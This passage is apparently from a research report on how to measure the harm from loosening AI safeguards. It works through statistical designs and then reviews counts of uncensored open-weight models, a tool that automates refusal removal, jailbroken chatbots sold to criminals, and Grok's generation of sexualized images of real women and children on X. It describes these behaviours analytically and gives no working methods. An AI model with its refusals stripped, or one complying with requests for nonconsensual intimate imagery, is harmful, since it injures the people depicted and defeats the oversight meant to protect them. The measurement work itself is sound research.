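Suppose the "elsewhere" in the invented example was two platforms, one with three times as many posts as the other. Harmful posts rose from 6 to 8 per 10,000 on the larger platform and from 14 to 20 on the smaller. Neither started near the affected platform's rate of 10, but the average of their rates, with each platform weighted equally, started at 10 and rose to 14. The affected platform's rate rose to 18, so the estimated effect is 18 − 14, or 4 per 10,000.

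This method assumes that a blend of platforms that matched the affected group before the change would have kept matching it without the change. A match in one month is easy to arrange and is weak evidence for this, so the blend should track the affected group's ups and downs over a long period. A poor match before the change is the clearest warning sign. The comparison platforms must also be unaffected by the change, which is hard to ensure if a company loosens a model that several of them use.

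In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a variant of this method to see whether Italians got around the ban. They compared Italy with other EU countries on searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be abroad. On the first working day after the ban, searches rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, another tool for hiding a user's location, rose by about 10% over the week. Programmers who kept using ChatGPT this way still counted as cut off, which would make the ban's measured effect too small. If a company loosened a model in one country and people elsewhere used VPNs to reach it, the measured effect of loosening would also be too small.

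### Interrupted time series

When a company loosens a model everywhere on the same day, no unaffected group may be left. Researchers can then extend the outcome's earlier trend past the date of the change and compare it with what happened, as they have done with companion chatbots. The equation allows for both a sudden jump and a new slope:

**outcome = starting level + old trend × time + jump at the change + change in trend × time since the change**

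Suppose harmful posts on the affected platform had risen from 7 to 8, 9 and then 10 per 10,000 in the months before the change. If that trend had continued, the rate would have been 11 the following month. It was 18, so the estimated jump is 7. This is more than the 5 from difference-in-differences because extrapolating the trend doesn't account for the rise in harmful posts elsewhere.

Comparing outcomes before and after a loosening assumes that the old trend would have continued without it, and anything else that happened around the same date can make that assumption false. News coverage is a common problem because a controversial loosening makes headlines, which can lead more people to try the model or report harm from it. The time of year can also affect outcomes. For example, ChatGPT for Teens began rolling out on August 18, shortly before or after many teenagers returned to school,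 so their mood and sleep might have changed that month anyway.

The rollout was also gradual; Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI expected it to take up to two weeks. A researcher should leave out those weeks or model them separately, because only some teenagers had the new version then. It also helps to repeat the analysis with many false dates. If jumps of the same size often appear at those dates, the jump at the real date is weak evidence of an effect.

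### Plain before-and-after

The weakest design subtracts the earlier figure from the later one, which gives 18 − 10 = 8 in the invented example. This difference measures the effect only if nothing else changed, and the design has no earlier trend or comparison group to check that.

Common Sense Media used this design to test ChatGPT for Teens, sending the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. For the 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had picked out as calling for some kind of crisis support, the share of answers naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, slightly more than the margin of error of about 9 points. The share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The launch thus seems to have had mixed effects on the quality of the answers.

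A before-and-after comparison is more convincing for outputs than for harm, because the testers control the requests. But Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because if those answers had also stopped naming hotlines, the likely cause would be a change to the model rather than the teen settings.

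### Rare outcomes need enormous groups

Even a perfect design can fail if the outcome is rare. Suppose an event strikes 14 in 100,000 people a year, which is close to the recent suicide rate in the United States, and a loosening raises it by 10%, to 15.4. For rare events, the size of each group should be about:

**person-years per group = 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₂ − *r*₁)²**

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the yearly rates without and with the loosening, and a person-year is one person followed for one year. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's *power*) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Putting in the rates gives:

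**7.85 × (0.00014 + 0.000154) ÷ (0.000014)² ≈ 11.8 million**

A study would therefore need about 12 million person-years in each group. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

| Rise in the event | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 million |
| 50% | 560,000 |
| 100% | 170,000 |

These figures assume that the loosening affects everyone in the group. If only one person in ten ever sees a changed answer, a 10% rise among them is a 1% rise overall, and each group needs about 1.1 billion person-years. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so even a study that split all of them between the two groups would have to run for more than two years.

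The age cutoff has the same problem. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so comparing everyone within a year of that birthday would take about three years to reach 12 million person-years on each side, if they all used ChatGPT and OpenAI enforced the rule perfectly. With the 40-point jump from the earlier example, it would take about 18 years. If, in addition, only 40% of young people used ChatGPT, it would take more than a century.

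A study that finds no change in suicides may therefore have had little chance of detecting one. Researchers should report the largest increase that their data can't rule out. They can also study a more common outcome, such as severe distress. If 10% of people report it in a year, detecting a rise to 11% takes only about 15,000 people per group. But loosening restrictions could affect distress without affecting suicide, or the reverse. Counts of conversations flagged by a company's own filters are an even riskier substitute, because relaxing a filter can lower the count while harm stays the same or rises.

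### Who holds the data, and what access would add

Different organizations hold the necessary records. AI companies have records of which accounts had which version and what users asked. Health agencies and hospitals have records of who died or needed treatment, and social platforms have records of what people posted and reported. A study of deaths or injuries would have to link at least two of these sources, under strict privacy rules because the conversations and medical records are sensitive.

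Access to company data would help even without such a link. Change.org staff confirmed the tool's launch dates to Corpus and colleagues, which removed one source of error. But the site had also tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. The researchers had to leave out that period because they didn't know which users had the tool, or even what share did. Records of who had it might have given them a randomized comparison. For ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI could supply the share of users on each version at each age, which the fuzzy cutoff formula requires.

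Preregistration would also keep researchers from choosing whichever version of an analysis gives the most striking result, because they publish their outcome, comparison group, period and equation before they look at the data. Corpus and colleagues named comments within 30 days as their main outcome in advance, and labeled their analysis of the petitions' similarity as a later addition. By contrast, the main results in the 2024 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky cover ten outcomes in four overlapping groups of users. With 40 estimates, about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The two researchers corrected for this, and their finding on accepted code changes held up, but a correction can't account for analyses that researchers might have chosen and didn't.

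Italy's ban came as a surprise, so nobody could have preregistered a study before it, but researchers could still have filed a plan before downloading the data. Companies often announce a loosening months ahead, which leaves time to write a plan and collect baseline figures. The plan should also cover what the researchers will do if the company delays the change or never makes it, as happened with ChatGPT's adult mode.

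## Tracing the use of open-weight models stripped of refusals

Several steps lead to a crime that involves an uncensored model. Somebody alters a model and publishes it, and other people copy it, download it and sometimes build applications on it. Then a criminal uses its output, and a victim loses money or is harmed in some other way. Researchers can count the early steps because they happen in public, but the later ones mostly happen on private computers, where almost nobody can count them.

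### Counting models and copies

The most recent large count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company that covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched the main model-sharing site for 55 terms that people use to label altered models, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% of them as false hits. That left 12,360 entries:

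- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies, which repackage an uncensored model so that it runs on an ordinary computer
- 547 blends of several models
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

Each original had 2.4 copies on average, and three accounts made about half of all the copies. The site later removed one of those accounts, but copies of its models still exist, so takedowns make poor natural experiments.

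Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reached a similar total with a different method. Many models have incomplete descriptions, so the researchers traced where each one came from. They mapped which of 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets derived from which. They labelled 2,436 of the models from their descriptions, half as uncensored and half as restricted, and trained a program to classify the rest. If a model's parent is uncensored and its training data is full of harmful answers, for example, the model is probably uncensored too. The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these models, which answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 restricted models.

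| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Models classed as uncensored | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 75% | 67% |
| Applications found in public code | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |
| Who classified them | Two security professionals | An AI model, in one pass |

The two totals are close partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any, while 10a Labs looks for models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. Simpler counts rely on labels alone. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public radio report from May, reports over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

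### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched public code for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, or have one as their default. Of the 1,643 it found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. It classed 25% of all the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The last criterion is broad enough to cover a good deal of legal material.

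The AI classified the remaining 75% as "ambiguous". There was no category for harmless applications, although a program that summarizes documents offline could easily be harmless. 10a Labs acknowledges that nobody compared the AI's classifications with a human's, so the error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 1,045 code projects over seven days. The reviewers found 229 applications that ran on uncensored models and judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. Of those 14, 11 were for erotic role-play and three for erotic storytelling; none was a hacking tool. A larger share of applications may have been malicious by March 2026, but the different definitions and graders could also explain much of the gap between 6% and 25%, and neither figure measures crime.

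The same researchers found more worrying uses among commercial websites. They began with 853 sites that advertised uncensored AI and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to generate text. They identified the underlying models for 65 sites, and 52 of those used uncensored ones. Erotic role-play was again the most common service, on 37 sites, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users, and some of its prompts reportedly involved child sexual abuse. The site had begun removing such prompts, but their creators kept looking for ways around the rules.

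Most of the 52 sites also offered restricted or closed models, so a site's user count doesn't show how many people chose an uncensored model or what they did with it.

### Why downloads aren't users, and users aren't victims

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model across 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. That total overstates downloads of models stripped of refusals, because about 73 million of them (40%) were for seven ordinary models that the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI had published themselves, with nothing stripped out. These seven are on the list because they had few safeguards to begin with, and many people presumably downloaded them for that reason or for no particular reason. The average is also misleading for the rest, since only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

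Even for a model that somebody did alter, the download count doesn't measure how many people use it. A server that reinstalls the same model every night can add a download each time, but a website can download a model once and serve thousands of people. Likes are no better a measure, because a user can like a model without running it and most users never leave likes.

Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads. If automated systems made half of them and everyone else downloaded it twice, the model reached 2,500 people. If 2% of those people wanted it for crime, that leaves 50, and some of them will have gone back to whatever they used before. (These figures are invented, and nobody has good values for any of them.)

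In November 2026, a security researcher's headline claimed more than 2,400 victims of five "uncensored" models with hidden malicious instructions or software. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the figure was the number of downloads, 2,428. Two of the models accounted for 1,946 of these. Their files contained a program for taking over a Windows computer, but whoever published them added the trigger only on November 26, a day before the count. Anyone who had downloaded them earlier had the program without the trigger. The files were dangerous, but they could have harmed far fewer than 2,400 people. Most discussions of uncensored models treat users as the threat, but in this case the users were also at risk.

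Counting running systems would measure actual use more directly. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that in January 2026 researchers found thousands of internet-connected servers running open-weight models, with safeguards removed in hundreds of cases. Such a scan misses laptops that can't be reached from the internet, and it can't show how owners use their servers.

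### The tool of November 2025

The 10a Labs data contain something close to a natural experiment. Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how models work inside. Then a free tool automated the job. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338:

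**338 − 89 = 249 extra models a month**

This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but the timing is unusually good evidence. No model in the October data came from the tool, while 132 did in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. The number of accounts that had ever published an original also rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, with about 29 new accounts a month before the release and 92 a month after it.

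The tool probably caused most of the jump, but the increase of 249 models a month is not a clean estimate of its effect. The tool made about 54% of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, the tool made about 183 of the 338 models a month and other methods made 155. So output from other methods seems to have risen too, from 89. There are at least two possible reasons. The 89 is an average over nearly two years, so if output was already growing, the level just before the release was higher. Also, 21% of the originals carry no sign of how they were made, so some of the 155 may have come from the tool. Substitution would have lowered the output of other methods, because some people who used the tool would otherwise have altered their models by hand.

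Applications followed a different timetable, growing from about 30 new ones a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool existed, so the tool can't have started it. 10a Labs points instead to a registry that was maturing around that time and lets developers install a model with one command. The registry is mentioned in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while downloading from the main sharing site is mentioned in 14%. Of all the applications, 30% use a single family of uncensored models that the registry offered by default.

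This suggests that ease of use limits applications more than the supply of models does. A developer needs only one model that works. Originals had been accumulating at 89 a month, so there were already about 2,000 to choose from when the tool appeared. The next thousand mostly duplicated them and may have had almost no additional effect.

But the data can't prove that the registry caused the growth, because there is no exact date when the registry matured and other things changed in the same months. AI coding assistants were making every kind of software easier to write. The models available for altering were also changing. Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen went from 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025.

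Applications built on uncensored models became roughly five or six times as common, but 10a Labs does not compare this growth with that of applications built on ordinary open-weight models from the same registry. A difference-in-differences comparison would help, because if the ordinary group also grew fivefold, the growth would have little to do with missing refusals.

The experiment also does not measure crime, since the last outcome it tracks is the number of applications. The data end about four months after the tool's release, which leaves little time for the extra models to be built into finished software, so an effect on applications could still appear later.

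### What criminals say they use

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of use among criminals. They selected 97,895 discussions that touched on AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, from an archive of cybercrime forums. A computer model grouped these by topic, and two researchers read and coded 3,203 of them. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others.

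Sellers on these forums regularly advertised unrestricted chatbots, supposedly retrained for crime, which the researchers call "Dark AI". Many people asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or write working malware. Users complained that the chatbots wrote bad code unless an expert guided them. People claiming to have built one much-publicized chatbot conceded that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better.

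Interest in such products has declined since early 2024. Forum members mostly wanted mainstream models, and skilled users often didn't need to get around restrictions because they were asking for routine code. Beginners already had access to ready-made attack scripts, which worked better for them than anything they could get from a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues extended the data to July 2026 and found that the main change was widespread use of Anthropic's Claude, again for ordinary programming.

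Lin and colleagues found similarly little on three forums, where 32 of 16,106 listings concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users mostly explained how to set up a private alternative to the commercial criminal chatbots. Those 12 listings are better evidence of an effect than such a small number would usually be, because someone who follows the instructions no longer needs the forum and may never mention uncensored models there again.

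Some products sold to criminals as uncensored AI actually run on commercial models. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot that promised criminals "no filters, no guardrails" but resold jailbroken access to Grok. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google found that a toolkit advertised as tailor-made ran on public models such as Gemini. A researcher who relied on sellers' claims to count crimes committed with "uncensored AI" would therefore attribute to open-weight models some crimes that were committed with commercial ones.

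An advertisement is also weak evidence of use. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports on another subscription, which the security company Sophos found could generate malware. This establishes that someone offered it for sale and that it could do at least some of what the seller promised, but not how many people bought it or whether any of them attacked anyone.

The forum studies also have gaps. Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded organized crime groups and government hackers, and people with a profitable method have reason not to share it. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) adds that it is unclear how much of the activity on such forums is related to crime.

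### Threat reports and crime figures

AI companies publish reports on how criminals misuse their products. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) describes a later report that covers misuse of Claude up to August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and hacking. These reports can be detailed because Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but it can't see what the same people ask a model running on their own computers.

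Google has a wider view, since it also investigates break-ins for clients. In February 2026 it reported that attackers were becoming more productive with AI. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move to industrial-scale use. In a September report, Google warned that AI was extending the reach of attackers with few resources, according to Townsend's (2026) *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. That warning is about AI in general, so it doesn't show how much uncensored models contributed.

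Investigators sometimes obtain records of what attackers typed to a model. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses such records, which the security group Cisco Talos collected from the attackers' own machines. The analysis covers mainstream cloud tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so it can't show how often attackers prefer an uncensored model. Similar records from programs that run models locally could show this.

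Police and fraud statistics measure outcomes more directly, but they usually record the offence and the loss, not which program wrote the message. A rise in reported scams in 2026 could come from uncensored models, ordinary chatbots, or causes unrelated to AI. Hughes and colleagues cite one study that found more reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. But ChatGPT is a restricted model, and many other things changed in the same period.

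10a Labs, Lin and colleagues, and Hughes and colleagues document supply, applications, advertisements and conversations. None of them links uncensored models to a change in the amount of crime.

### Poor visibility or small effects?

One explanation is that the harm occurs but researchers can't see it. Developers can't monitor models on private computers, and the victim of a scam can't tell which model wrote the email. The evidence that surfaces tends to be anecdotal. WYSU mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to an alteration tool. Neither account establishes that a crime followed, but many more people could be misusing these models without posting about it.

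A modest effect would also be undetectable in the statistics. Suppose a country records 100,000 frauds a month, give or take 5,000. If uncensored models added 1,000 a month, the harm to those victims would be serious, but no analyst looking at the total would notice the increase.

The other explanation is that the effect has been small so far. Hughes and colleagues make a good argument for this. Forum members gain status and customers by showing off methods that work, so a real advance should leave traces even if many users keep quiet. The same forums do contain plenty of evidence that AI has changed spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. A search that finds those effects but almost nothing for uncensored chatbots is more informative than one that finds nothing anywhere.

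A small effect is also plausible. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests showed that removing refusals produces drafts that are more ready to use but adds no new knowledge. Criminals who can get such a draft from a mainstream model by making the request sound innocent gain little from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

That reasoning depends on uncensored models being weaker, which may not remain true. Forum members complained that the open-weight models they could run were slow and much less capable. By November 2026, George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, was describing open-weight models as almost as good as the best commercial ones (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, but the gap has certainly narrowed. Commercial models have also become harder to jailbreak, which gives criminals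 another reason to switch to open-weight ones.

For everyday cybercrime up to mid-2026, small effects seem the better explanation, because beginners would have sought help and boasted about the results on the forums. The forums are a poor place to look for organized groups or a lone person planning violence, and in those cases the available evidence hardly favors either explanation.

Police could produce better data by recording, in the same way every year, whether the computers they seize hold an uncensored model and whether the suspect used it in the offence. Researchers could also track prices, as Hughes and colleagues suggest for services that sell sexualized images, where a high price would be a sign that restrictions still make the images hard to produce. Similarly, if uncensored models have made phishing kits and scam scripts easier to write, these should have become cheaper relative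 to criminal services that involve no writing.

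## Counting sexual images after Grok gained photo editing on X

Grok's photo editing left a public record, unlike uncensored models on private computers. Anyone on X could reply to a photo, tag the chatbot's account and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. The outputs were images, but people requested them in words from a chatbot. Several groups counted them within weeks, which makes this the best-measured release of a permissive AI product.

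### From launch to limits

X offered users the editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to The Independent. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that people had already been using Grok's account since that summer to make sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people.

On December 31, two days after the launch, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 in the previous nine days.

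X then limited the feature to paying users, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues and January 9 according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On January 14, X also restricted Grok's ability to undress real people on the platform. Neither change reportedly applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

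Nobody has published the share of images that were sexualized in the days just before the launch, but the totals give a minimum for the increase. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualized images of women. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualized images of women, the increase would be about 1.5 million in nine days.

It is harder to say how much of that increase came from the feature and how much from Musk's post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated a total of about 4.6 million images for the slightly longer period from December 29 to January 8. Subtracting the newspaper's 4.4 million leaves roughly 200,000 images for the two days between the launch and the post, or 100,000 a day. The same arithmetic gives about 16,000 a day for the week before the launch, so use may have grown sixfold before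 Musk's post. However, a 5% discrepancy between the two estimates would account for all 200,000 images.

### Four counts

Four groups sorted samples of Grok's images by content. Bouchaud (2026) made the earliest count in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. The New York Times and CCDH each published a count on January 22. The most detailed count is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a November study from Delft University of Technology by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026).

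| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | Dec 31 – Jan 8 | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Feb 19 – Mar 27 |
| Sample | About 20,000 images | 525,000 images from Jan 1–7 | 20,000 random images | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A sexualized image of a woman | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar, or any sexual fluids | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
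| Classifier | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plus a manual check of 100 images | Two AI models, plus a manual check of a selection | An AI tool | Alibaba's Qwen3.5, plus a manual check of everything it flagged |
| Result | 53% | 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The first three results are closer than they seem. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men, children, and sexual poses in ordinary clothes. The studies also cover different periods, and the first four days of Bouchaud's came before the editing feature existed.

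Two other early counts show how much the total depends on the definition. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour. On December 31, the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute, or 60 an hour, in the image stream it was watching. Indicator, which reports this figure, says Copyleaks called it conservative.

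### Why 65% and 3% don't show a fall

The 65% and 3% in the last two columns measure different things, so they do not show a fall after X imposed its limits.

CCDH's tool analyzed only the finished images. Its definition covers both an invented woman on a beach and Musk in a bikini. As Engadget points out, CCDH did not consider the prompts, so its total combines edits of real people's photos with images Grok made from text alone. The total can't show how many of the 3 million images were nonconsensual.

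Fontana and colleagues looked at the request, the original photo if there was one, and the result. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer rejected 42% of these, leaving 1,526, or 3.05% of the sample. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. Without those, the share is 2.94%.

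If only one in 20 of the images CCDH counted would have met this stricter definition, the comparable figure for January would be 3.25%, and the share would have barely changed by March. If all of them would have met it, the share fell by about 95%. The published data don't show what fraction would have met it, and Fontana and colleagues say they can't determine whether the abuse became more or less common.

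The 3% figure could also be too low. The researchers couldn't load the images in another 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them, and abusive images are probably more likely than others to disappear. If every missing image was abusive, the share would be 5.8%. Three of the researchers labeled the same 200 conversations and agreed substantially, but not completely, on what counts as intimate. Only one person reviewed the full set, to limit exposure to disturbing material.

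The 3% also isn't a compliance rate, because the sample contains only conversations in which Grok produced an image and leaves out any request it refused outright. If Grok had refused nine such requests for every one it fulfilled, the result would still be 3%.

Better evidence of a fall comes from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped from around half in the group's first sample to below 10% by January 13–14. The group made both measurements on the same platform, so this is the closest available to a like-for-like comparison.

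X introduced its limits on undressing real people on January 14, when this second period was ending, but most of the drop seems to have come earlier, after X began charging. The people who had been asking for these images may not have wanted to pay, or may have tired of the joke. X may also have switched on safeguards before announcing them, and AI Forensics credits safeguards for the drop.

Conger and colleagues report that charging for the feature significantly reduced the number of images Grok made, so the number fell as well as the share. In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year, at least a quarter requested an image. In the Delft study, only 2.5% of about 2 million conversations led to one. Not every request leads to an image, but a gap that wide suggests that making images had become a much smaller part of how people used Grok.

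But the abuse continued in February and March, when the daily share was mostly in the low single digits and slightly above 6% on one day. X's limits were supposed to prevent such edits, so every confirmed case either got past the safeguards or fell outside them.

### The estimate for children

CCDH also estimated that Grok made 23,338 sexualized images of children. According to a table reproduced by The Decoder, 101 of the 20,000 images CCDH sampled, or 0.505%, likely showed children. Applying that percentage to the total of 4.62 million images gives roughly 23,300.

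The margin-of-error formula for compliance rates also gives the sampling error here, with the more exact 1.96 in place of 2:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.00098**

Multiplying that margin by 4.62 million gives about 4,540 images either way, so the 95% range runs from about 18,800 to 27,900. The same calculation for all sexualized images gives 3.0 million, plus or minus 30,000, or about 1%.

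These ranges assume that the classifier sorted every image correctly, and its mistakes may matter more than sampling error. CCDH reported an accuracy score of 95% for identifying sexualized images, but that score is little evidence of how well the tool could tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. If it mistook one sexualized adult in 400 for a child, about 32 of the 101 images would be errors, and the estimate would fall to 16,000. If it instead recognized only two-thirds of the children, the true number would be about 35,000. Both results lie outside the range from sampling alone.

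Bouchaud's count for AI Forensics suggests that errors of this size are realistic. Gemini classified about 400 of the 20,000 images (2%) as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire (0.15% of the sample). CCDH's share is more than three times as high. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though the different dates and CCDH's broader definition may explain part of it.

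Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates CCDH's finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it includes images of children in swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition. Even the lower share, 0.15%, would be alarming, since applied to CCDH's total it would mean about 7,000 sexualized images of girls and young women in eleven days.

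### Who made the requests, and who was targeted

The 1,526 confirmed cases in the Delft study came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had Grok make an image. Most of these users accounted for only one case each, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. Closing those nine accounts beforehand would have prevented their cases, unless their owners opened new ones.

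Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5 to describe the targets and checked samples of its answers by hand. 86% of conversations had a single target, and 81% of all targets appeared to be women. The model was 99.5% accurate on apparent gender but only 52% accurate on whether someone was a private individual, a celebrity, an online creator or something else. Its estimate that 23% of the targets were private individuals is therefore unreliable, and the researchers think it is probably too low.

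The most frequently targeted celebrities each appeared in 28 conversations, under 2% of the total, so the abuse was spread over many people. Bouchaud found even fewer famous people around New Year, when Gemini recognized a public figure in only 6% of images. That percentage covers all images, sexual or not, and a model that recognizes world leaders and footballers will miss most people with a modest online following.

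Users targeted men differently from women. *Grok’d*, from the research organization Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analyzed 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on January 7. Of these, 72% concerned women, and nearly all of those were sexual. Two-thirds of the requests about men were sexual too, but many also aimed to humiliate them, for example with racial caricatures. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so its percentages describe the abuse found that way, not Grok's use in general.

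Users often targeted other people. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post, though this includes harmless uses such as fact-checking. Most of the images of apparent minors that Bouchaud examined involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and had often asked Grok for an innocent edit. Other users then requested sexual or degrading versions in the comments.

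### From images to injuries

None of the four counts measures how many people suffered or how badly. Even the number of victims is unknown. Three million images could involve far fewer than three million people, because one photo can lead to many images and some images show people who don't exist. Bouchaud documents at least five abusive requests under the same teenager's post.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made far more images, 1.8 million in nine days, but many of them show a woman in a bikini, while the forum's videos were pornographic, so the comparison is better evidence of speed and reach than of total harm.

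Good evidence shows that this kind of abuse can do serious harm. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clare McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. Victims described isolation, broken relationships and a sense that their whole existence was under threat. However, the study predates Grok, and multiplying its findings by the number of images wouldn't give the total harm. An explicit fake of a private person that reaches classmates or colleagues probably does much more damage than a bikini edit of a film star that few people see.

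Harm also depends on how long an image stays up. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15, and some images remained available through direct links after X had removed the posts. Reporting an image may not help much. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported some nude images to X as nonconsensual and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual.

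A study of harm to the people depicted would need to contact them, or at least track how many sought help. Helplines for victims of intimate-image abuse could count the weekly contacts that mention Grok and check whether total contacts rose after December 29. The total matters because some offenders who used Grok would otherwise have used another tool. The weekly counts would also show whether X's January limits reduced requests for help.

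### What hotline reports show

Existing counts of reports to hotlines for child sexual abuse material might serve as an outcome measure. In the United States, technology companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

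NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon, which was scanning the data it uses to train AI models. Amazon's reports make up about three-quarters of both the total and the increase over 2024.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labeled "Generative AI", which companies use for different things. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked it about 380,000 times for files that seemed to match known abuse images of real children. By Amazon's account, none of the files was AI-generated. Many may not have shown abuse, because the company deliberately used a loose matching threshold that produced a high percentage of false alarms. For half a year, news reports and a press release for a Senate bill treated the numbers as evidence of a flood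 of AI-made images.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports:

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
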